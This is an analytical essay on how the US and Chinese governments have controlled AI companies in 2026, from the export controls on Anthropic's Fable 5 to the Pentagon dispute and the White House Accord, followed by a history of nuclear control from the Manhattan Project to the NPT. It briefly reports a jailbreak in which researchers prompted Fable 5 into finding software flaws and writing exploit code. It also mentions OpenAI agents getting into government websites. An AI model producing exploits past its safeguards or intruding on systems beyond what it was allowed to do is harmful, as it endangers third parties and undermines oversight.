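The nearest substitute is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, even if no public money paid for the work. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, had requested it. The government withdrew the order within two months, after a public row.

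An AI company can avoid this law by not applying for a patent, and companies often prefer to keep their training methods secret anyway. A company is more likely to come under government secrecy rules by cooperating with the government, through classified contracts, staff with security clearances, and government tests whose details it is not allowed to publish.

### Export controls on chips and models

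Export controls, the rules on what a country's firms may send abroad, are the strongest tool Washington has used. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. These rules affect laboratories that no American inspector could enter, because many of them want chips that American companies design. Commerce can also skip the usual public procedure by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence. Just Security, a legal journal, notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China.

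In June 2026 the department used the same tool on a model for the first time. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, even in Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for everybody because it could not reliably check its users' nationality.

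The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software flaws and, in one case, writing code to exploit one. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI czar, said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known. It later reported that much weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find them too. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in restoring access to its product, but outsiders can check the claim fairly easily.

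The Commerce Department restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Lutnick required Anthropic to tell the government about malicious activity, to find and deal with security risks, and to help with standards for later models. The company also promised officials earlier access to its strongest models and added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often.

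It is uncertain whether any of this was legal. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's authority plausible, at least for a model's parameters, since these are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the parameters. They send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, and export law has not traditionally covered that kind of remote service. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

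The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The letter applied to foreigners from every country, but the rule it cited concerns military intelligence users in a few listed countries, including China and Russia. Commerce might answer that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training on the replies. According to the essay, though, regulators have not treated the possibility of extracting technology as a release of it. One company sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

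The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a crate with a serial number. The Fable order is a partial exception. It worked within hours because the models ran on computers that one company controlled, but it could not separate foreigners from Americans. The objection is much stronger for open-weight models, because an order to the developer cannot retrieve a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

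### Purchasing power

The American military buys a great deal of software, and a large customer can ask for changes. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. They then negotiated how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States.

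When the talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws, rather than simply taking the Pentagon's business elsewhere, which few people could have complained about. According to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*, the aim was to stop all military suppliers from contracting with the company. Trump also ordered the rest of the government to stop using its products. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment.

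Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different decisions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, Lin found "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning that officials had punished the company for criticising them in the press. In August she struck that designation down for good, Washington Technology reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). One of her reasons was that the military had kept using Claude, including in the war with Iran, according to TechSpot.

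Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. The other designation was still in force, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of an operation. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation that Lin had accepted under the other law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

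For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's rulings stopped the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The company says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars, and it was considering a further appeal.

Anthropic kept its restrictions, so the Pentagon did not get what it originally asked for. But the Pentagon had other laboratories to buy from and did not need all of them to agree, and those laboratories could see what Anthropic had lost by refusing.

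### Approval before release

A government could also require every laboratory to get permission before releasing a model, much as drug companies must before they sell a medicine. Members of Congress have proposed laws like this, but none has passed. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary system instead. Developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The NSA runs classified tests to help decide which models the system covers.

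President Trump's executive order seeking government review of AI models includes a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing" (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" and points out how much machinery it creates. Before the order, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had voluntary agreements to test models before release, under a process that Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces to the Biden administration.

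The first weeks did not feel very voluntary to the companies. Ten days after signing the order, the administration shut off Anthropic's Fable 5. Two weeks later, it allowed OpenAI to begin a limited preview of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complained publicly that this sort of process should not become "the long-term default". Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that both companies wanted fixed procedures instead of case-by-case decisions. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law set out a fair and transparent way to do it.

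This control may be more extensive than the public knows. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than it has disclosed, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei writes favorably about the arrangement but compares it to "a secret regulatory regime". The claim needs some caution because the article does not name the models or the people who described the process. If the claim is right, the United States already has a form of licensing that no legislature voted for and that companies cannot easily challenge in court.

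### The White House Accord

The administration's public arrangement is much gentler. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the accord as a way of working with the companies instead of regulating them.

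The agreement had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six signatories (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). Each company must now form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

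The auditors will not report to the state either. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta explained that their findings would go to a committee, which in practice means each company's own board. This is a very weak way to take control of AI. But it does create a habit of meeting deadlines that officials announce, and the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, whose responsibilities include the NSA.

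### The cryptography request

Officials can also pressure a laboratory informally, with no legal basis, simply by asking it to do something. A laboratory that depends on the government for export licences, contracts and goodwill will be reluctant to refuse. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement over Fable 5 a "fragile truce", and a company in that position has particular reason to comply.

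In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. According to Faisal's summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency also wanted only a small team that coordinated closely with it to do any further work. VandeHei adds that the companies had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. It was unclear whether every laboratory complied.

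The two companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause, and they agreed with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Three days later the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026).

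Even by the companies' account, then, the government gained a say in what two private laboratories made public about their own mathematics, without issuing a secrecy order. The reason may have been good, since few people would want a company to publish a method for breaking bank encryption. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the government's involvement was advice and how much was pressure, and a formal order would at least have given the companies something to appeal.

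### China's hold over its AI companies

The Chinese government has less need to improvise. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow national rules on content. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. This legally required approval comes before release and covers what a chatbot may say about politics. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and Communist Party committees operate inside many private firms.

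Ownership plays a smaller part in China's control of AI companies than outsiders might expect. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in a key ByteDance subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. The authorities also use informal pressure. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that they had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Chinese AI is "state-controlled" in the sense that the state sets limits on companies, but private companies still develop most of the leading models and compete fiercely with one another.

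On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry says that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse.

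The Chinese draft restricts remote access less severely than Washington did with Fable 5, but its treatment of open models is more worrying for people who rely on them. The exemption protects models that Chinese companies have already published. Future models would still need a simplified licence, which the state could use to hold them back. That seems at odds with Fu Cong's praise of open-source AI at the UN. The list is only a draft, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

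### The argument over nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the American government to go much further and confiscate the AI companies. He made the case in a column for the news site Zeteo in October 2026, and expanded on it after readers mistook it for a call to bail the companies out. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he starts from the industry's own statements. One senior Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and the companies expect their products to replace a great many office workers. Ackerman concludes that a handful of rich men hold "a weapon of mass destruction", that this is a question of sovereignty, and that the public should take it from them without paying.

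Sacks, from the opposite side of politics, made the same connection in June 2026, remarking that the laboratories invite nationalisation when they compare AI to nuclear weapons. This is a sensible prediction about politics, since a government that believed the comparison would be unlikely to leave AI with a start-up. But it does not settle whether the comparison is true, and if AI were as dangerous as a nuclear bomb, it would remain so even if the laboratories described it in milder words.

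Ackerman's plan faces serious legal obstacles. Ackerman suggests using the Defense Production Act, but Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The remaining powers could force a company to serve the government before other customers, but would not give the government ownership. Congress could pass a new law, but the government would then have to compensate the owners. Görgen reports that Anthropic alone was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion when it prepared to sell shares to the public.

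Nationalisation also faces practical obstacles. A laboratory's value lies largely in its staff, who could leave. Many are foreigners, and Rozenshtein warned that even barring them from their own company's models could threaten the American lead. Nationalisation would also capture only the American part of the technology. Chinese companies would keep working, and people who had downloaded open-weight models would still have their copies.

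For people who fear state control, the most relevant objection to public ownership is that nobody in a state laboratory could refuse the government's demands, unless Congress built in some protection. Anthropic could say no to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance because it was a separate company with its own lawyers. Ackerman worries about the industry "embedding itself within the Security State", and public ownership could complete that process. A supporter might answer that voters can at least remove a government but have no vote at Anthropic or OpenAI. That is true, though elections are a slow way to control a classified programme.

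### Do the companies control the state?

Görgen has the opposite worry, arguing that the Accord turned the laboratories' self-regulation into government policy, only days after news that OpenAI's agents had got into American and Australian government websites. OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have meanwhile been planning their own standards body, which would decide, among other things, how companies report such incidents.

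The June order is further evidence. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says that Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives. Anthropic has drafted and lobbied for a bill that, as Ackerman describes it, would let regulators block a model that risked killing more than 50 people or causing a billion dollars of damage. Ackerman is unfair to read this as permission to kill the first 50, because other laws would still apply to smaller harms. But it is a little strange for a company to propose the threshold at which the government may block its models.

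The companies' greatest advantage over the government is probably knowledge. Officials learned about the cryptographic weaknesses because the laboratories told them. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models properly, so on most questions the government depends on the firms it is supposed to oversee.

But a government controlled by the companies would not have switched off Fable 5 three days after its launch, or fought Anthropic in two courts. The events of 2026 suggest that power is divided. The companies have been good at softening general rules, on which they can lobby together, while the government has been good at coercing individual companies, especially when a rival is ready to take the business. This balance is uncomfortable for the public because both kinds of success leave it without clear rules.

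### Which controls exist now

In the United States, the controls already in use are narrower than a takeover, though some of them are drastic.

| Means | Used on AI so far | Only proposed or threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | About 10% of Intel | Nationalising the laboratories |
| Emergency production powers | Reporting duties from 2023, revoked in 2025 | Forcing a laboratory to supply a model on military terms |
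| Secrecy | Classified government tests of models | A law making AI research secret, as for nuclear weapon designs |
| Export controls | Chips since 2022; two models in June 2026 | A law that clearly covers remote access to AI |
| Purchasing power | Keeping Anthropic out of military work | A government-wide ban, which a judge blocked |
| Approval before release | Voluntary review; reported secret vetting by the NSA | Compulsory licensing |
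| Informal pressure | Consultation over cryptography; a reported request to pause | |

China already requires approval for public AI services and can legally compel its companies to help the state, but its wider export controls are still in draft. The Chinese and American governments can each stop a company on their own territory from offering a particular model. The American government cannot yet direct a private laboratory's day-to-day research, and the proposals for an AI Manhattan Project would mostly have paid companies to do what they were already doing. The government could gain that power quickly if Congress agreed, and Congress has granted similar power once before, over atomic energy.

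## How did nuclear weapons come under the control of a few states?

The American government did not have to seize the atomic bomb from anyone, because there was no nuclear industry to nationalise when the army took over the bomb project in 1942. Physicists had split uranium atoms in university laboratories and had begun to keep some results out of their journals. The government then paid for the factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and the bombs themselves. Its contractors owned neither the plants nor what they produced.

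The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion at wartime prices, or roughly $48 billion in 2011 dollars (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Britain had started its own project earlier, but it ran short of resources and joined the American one as a junior partner.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to extend the monopoly to uranium ore. His officials worked with the British to buy uranium around the world, and in December 1945 he claimed to control 97% of global output. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the richest mine, Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, was so secret that it disappeared from maps. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, had advised in 1944 that other countries could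 catch up in four years. But few people could challenge Groves's estimate, because he controlled the secret information.

The secrecy also confused the government that imposed it. In January 1946 American military planners drew up a war plan that needed 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

### The monopoly becomes law

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Harry Truman signed that August, Congress set permanent rules for atomic energy and moved control from the army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Many scientists had campaigned for civilian control, but the change only moved the monopoly from one part of the government to another. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, Congress kept the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on information and created a legal category, "Restricted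 Data", for what they covered.

Besides imposing secrecy, the law gave the commission ownership of the country's fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. It also revoked every patent on inventions useful only for making such material or for atomic weapons, and promised the owners compensation. *Public Law 235* (1951), which amended the act, repeated that nobody could possess fissionable material without the commission's permission. These controls were much closer to a complete state takeover than anything the US government has done to AI companies, though there were very few private owners to object.

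The act denied access to allies as well as rivals. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had secretly agreed during the war that their countries would keep cooperating, but most American policymakers did not know about the agreement, and Truman ignored it when he found out. British scientists had helped to build the bomb, but Britain now had to work out much of the rest alone. It tested its own weapon in October 1952, and the two countries resumed close cooperation only in 1958. The act did nothing to stop the British programme, though it probably did not cause it, since the programme had restarted after Hiroshima.

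Congress linked nuclear secrecy to international control. The US Code section *Policy of Commission* still forbids exchanges of Restricted Data with other nations, apart from listed exceptions, until "effective and enforceable international safeguards" exist. American diplomats proposed such safeguards at the UN in the summer of 1946.

### From Bohr to the Acheson-Lilienthal report

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had asked for international control before anybody had a bomb. In meetings with Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, he urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. He warned that there would otherwise be an arms race after the war. He did not explain how control would work, who would inspect whom, or what would happen to the factories. Bohr thought he had made a good impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt began to wonder whether Bohr was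 a security risk, and Churchill thought he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

International control of atomic energy quickly became a respectable idea after Hiroshima. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they wanted it, and in December the Soviet Union agreed to create a UN Atomic Energy Commission, separate from the American commission of the same name. The State Department then asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the technical ideas. The other three were executives from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. In March 1946 they reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, so their plan became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

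*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected the obvious scheme, in which countries would run their own nuclear plants and inspectors would check that they were not making bombs. Because the technology could serve civilian or military purposes, inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with its mines and plants.

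The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that made fissionable material. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever the reason. Only the Authority would research atomic explosives, so that its staff knew enough to recognise a violation. Countries could still have research laboratories and power stations, with licences and fuel from the Authority.

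The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the ones on its territory, the other countries would be warned and would still have plants of their own. The plan was weakest on fuel for power stations. Oppenheimer hoped that the Authority could "denature" the fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it. Other scientists correctly objected to this idea as soon as the report came out.

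### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, so he rewrote their plan. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added punishment for violators. In his speech to the UN commission on 14 June (Baruch 1946, *The Baruch Plan*), he demanded that this punishment be "immediate, swift, and sure" and said that no country should be able to veto it.

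Baruch reasoned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, perhaps sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that the Security Council would be useless if the guilty country could block action. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) rightly calls the plan revolutionary. The United States proposed that an international body run its most important military industry, and that the great powers give up, on this subject, the veto they had insisted on a year earlier.

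Acheson and the commentator Walter Lippmann thought the veto was the wrong issue for Baruch to fight over. They argued that, with or without a veto, the arrangement would collapse if a great power broke the treaty, and the others would have to decide whether to go to war. Baruch nevertheless pressed the issue so hard in public that he could hardly compromise on it later.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* based on atomic energy (Gromyko, 1946). Governments would ban the bomb, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violators. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to prevent harmful uses. Gromyko said the veto "should be retained in any circumstances",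 according to N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

Critics complained that each government would be punishing itself. Gromyko replied in July that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports, but added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. This was an odd position, because the treaty would have required the United States, the only nuclear power, to disarm at once.

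### Who would go first

Both sides could accept a verified ban on nuclear weapons. They disagreed about how to get there because every stage would have required one of them to give up something it could not get back.

| Proposal | Early steps | When the United States gives up its bombs | Who is more exposed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, November 1945 | Sharing basic science, then inspections | At the end | Soviet Union |
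| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | International control of uranium and thorium | Late, at a time to be negotiated | Soviet Union |
| Baruch, June 1946 | A survey of the world's uranium and thorium | After controls and punishments are working | Soviet Union |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | A treaty banning the bomb | Within three months | United States |

In 1946, a survey of uranium would have shown the Americans how large a bomb programme the Soviet Union could support and where to find parts of it. American military planners badly lacked targets at the time. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. The United States would have kept making bombs in the meantime, and could have withdrawn with the information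 if it lost interest. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

The order of steps the Soviet Union proposed was just as lopsided. The United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could reliably check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The United States had also sent most of its soldiers home, and many American officials thought the bomb was what protected western Europe from the much larger Soviet army.

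The consultants had seen the difficulty and mostly left it to the diplomats. They wrote that the sequence of steps might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. They also reassured American readers that if the plan broke down, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The government printing office sold Barnard and colleagues' report to the public for 20 cents, so Soviet officials could read this reassurance.

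It is hard to think of an order of steps that would have satisfied both governments. The United States could have offered to stop making bombs on the day the survey began, which would have answered a complaint that *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, made about Baruch's plan. But the United States would still have had bombs when the Soviet Union had none. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have given it a list of Soviet targets.

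### Why the plans failed

The UN commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, apparently by mistake.) Gromyko was still asking for an early, separate ban on atomic weapons, according to a news report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, while the adopted text made the ban part of a single comprehensive treaty. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had effectively failed, according to OSTI's *international control*, an American government history.

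Soviet aims are probably the largest part of the explanation. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, follows the negotiations through cables in Stalin's papers. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin soon told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Holloway thinks it made sense for Stalin to attack Baruch's plan while offering an alternative that sounded reasonable, and does not take these moves as a sign that he wanted a deal. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

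Historians disagree more about whether the Americans were sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe think that Baruch and his advisers believed their plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and preferred no agreement to a weaker one. Shane Maddock argues in the 2010 book *Nuclear Apartheid* that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". If Maddock is right, the American offer was no more sincere than the Soviet one.

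The order of the steps supports Maddock's view, because the United States had to give up so little at the start. But if Stalin had accepted and cooperated, the Americans would eventually have had to hand over Oak Ridge, Hanford and the bombs, which is a lot to risk for publicity. Baruch may well have made the offer sincerely and also been quite content for the Soviet Union to refuse it. Summerscales recounts that Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", though Oppenheimer also thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why it failed.

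Secrecy and domestic politics made the American terms for international control stricter. In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada, and support for sharing atomic information fell. Truman had chosen Baruch largely to please Congress and conservative opinion, and soon regretted it. The scientists who most wanted international control were busy lobbying over the Atomic Energy Act. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, even though 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long.

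Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several of the causes would each have been enough to produce the failure. This seems right for the plans as written, but it is less certain that no plan could have worked. A government that has started building a weapon can still trade it away, and neither side ever offered the other terms that were safe to accept. Vladislav Zubok, a historian Zaidi and Dafoe cite, speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating, though that would have taken a lot of luck.

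### The end of the American monopoly

Generals including Curtis LeMay wanted to preserve the American monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, often a pacifist, wanted the United States to at least threaten war. But the American public was tired of fighting, and a strike might have led to a Soviet invasion of western Europe. The United States also had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later, and it did not know where most of the important targets were.

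The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about fifteen years sooner than Groves had expected. It had found enough uranium after all. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had helped, as had an official American history of the Manhattan Project, of which the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies. Groves had supported publishing the history, believing it would be of little use to the Soviets.

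The United States and the Soviet Union went on to develop hydrogen bombs, and their combined arsenals grew from more than 100 weapons in 1949 to more than 10,000 in 1959. France and China followed Britain in acquiring nuclear weapons, with first tests in 1960 and 1964.

### What the International Atomic Energy Agency can do

In 1953 Dwight Eisenhower offered to share American nuclear knowledge for peaceful purposes with countries that promised not to build weapons. He also proposed an international agency, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. It was much weaker than the agency the consultants had imagined. It does not own the world's mines or reactors, and by 1957 it could hardly have owned them, because prospectors had found uranium in far more places than anyone expected in 1946.

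The agency mostly inspects plants that countries run for themselves, an approach the consultants thought would fail on its own. A government that has accepted full inspection declares all its nuclear material and its location. Inspectors visit and compare the records with what they find. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, take samples, and measure radiation to check that a container's contents match its label. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anybody has opened a door or a drum. Summerscales reports that all the inspectors train on measuring instruments at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs.

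The inspectors look for missing material. The agency estimates that a first bomb might take 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and it schedules visits to detect a loss of that size before a government could turn it into a weapon. This works fairly well for declared material, but it failed in Iraq, where inspectors regularly visited the declared sites and learned only after the 1991 Gulf War that the country also had a large secret bomb programme.

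The agency then drew up an Additional Protocol, which most countries have since accepted. Governments that sign it must provide more information about their nuclear work, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice and test dust for traces of uranium or plutonium. Inspectors still cannot go wherever they like, and the agency cannot punish anyone. If its board finds that a country has broken its obligations, it reports the matter to the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto, as Gromyko had wanted.

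### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons set out the bargain that most of the world accepted. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, the same countries that now have permanent seats on the Security Council. They promised not to help anybody else get nuclear weapons. The other members promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

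The Non-Proliferation Treaty required states without nuclear weapons to renounce them first, and set no deadline for the five recognised nuclear states to disarm. Inspectors can check the other states' compliance from the first year, while the five have a duty to negotiate disarmament. The five let the IAEA into some of their civilian plants, but not their arsenals. They can fairly be criticised for writing their own privilege into international law, but most of the countries that signed also wanted some assurance that their neighbours would give up the bomb too.

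The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done well at limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s, but today only nine do. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. Nearly every state is now a member. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, three years before its first test. India's first nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, which shows that civilian help can be used to develop weapons.

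The armed states have a worse record of keeping their side of the bargain. They have far fewer warheads than during the Cold War, but the decline is slowing and may soon reverse, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In May, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row.

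### Nine states and 12,187 warheads

SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for possible use, roughly 130 more than a year before (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*). The rest were mostly retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. Russia and the United States own about 83% of the stockpiled warheads. China has around 620 and is adding to them faster than any other state, and North Korea has perhaps 60. Israel does not acknowledge having any. These estimates are getting harder to make because Britain and France no longer publish the size of their arsenals.

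The history of nuclear weapons gives a good deal of support to the fear that great powers will keep a dangerous technology for themselves. The United States tried to keep the bomb even from its closest ally. That attempt failed, as did every later attempt to keep out all new members, but the group of nuclear-armed states stayed small, and the first two still own most of the weapons. None of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has given up its arsenal.

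The history gives less support to the fear of a global authority. The Atomic Development Authority would have had mines, factories, laboratories and the right to refuse a licence, giving it more real power over a technology than any UN body has ever had. American officials designed it, and the American government proposed something close to it when a terrible war had made such ideas unusually popular. It never came into being because neither of the two strongest governments would accept being vulnerable while others set it up.

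The IAEA has real power, but mainly over countries without nuclear weapons. It works best when the great powers support it, and when a country defies it, it depends on them or on other governments willing to use force. In June 2025 the agency's board declared that Iran, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had broken its inspection obligations. Israel, which was not a member, began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days after that.

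## How far is AI like nuclear weapons?

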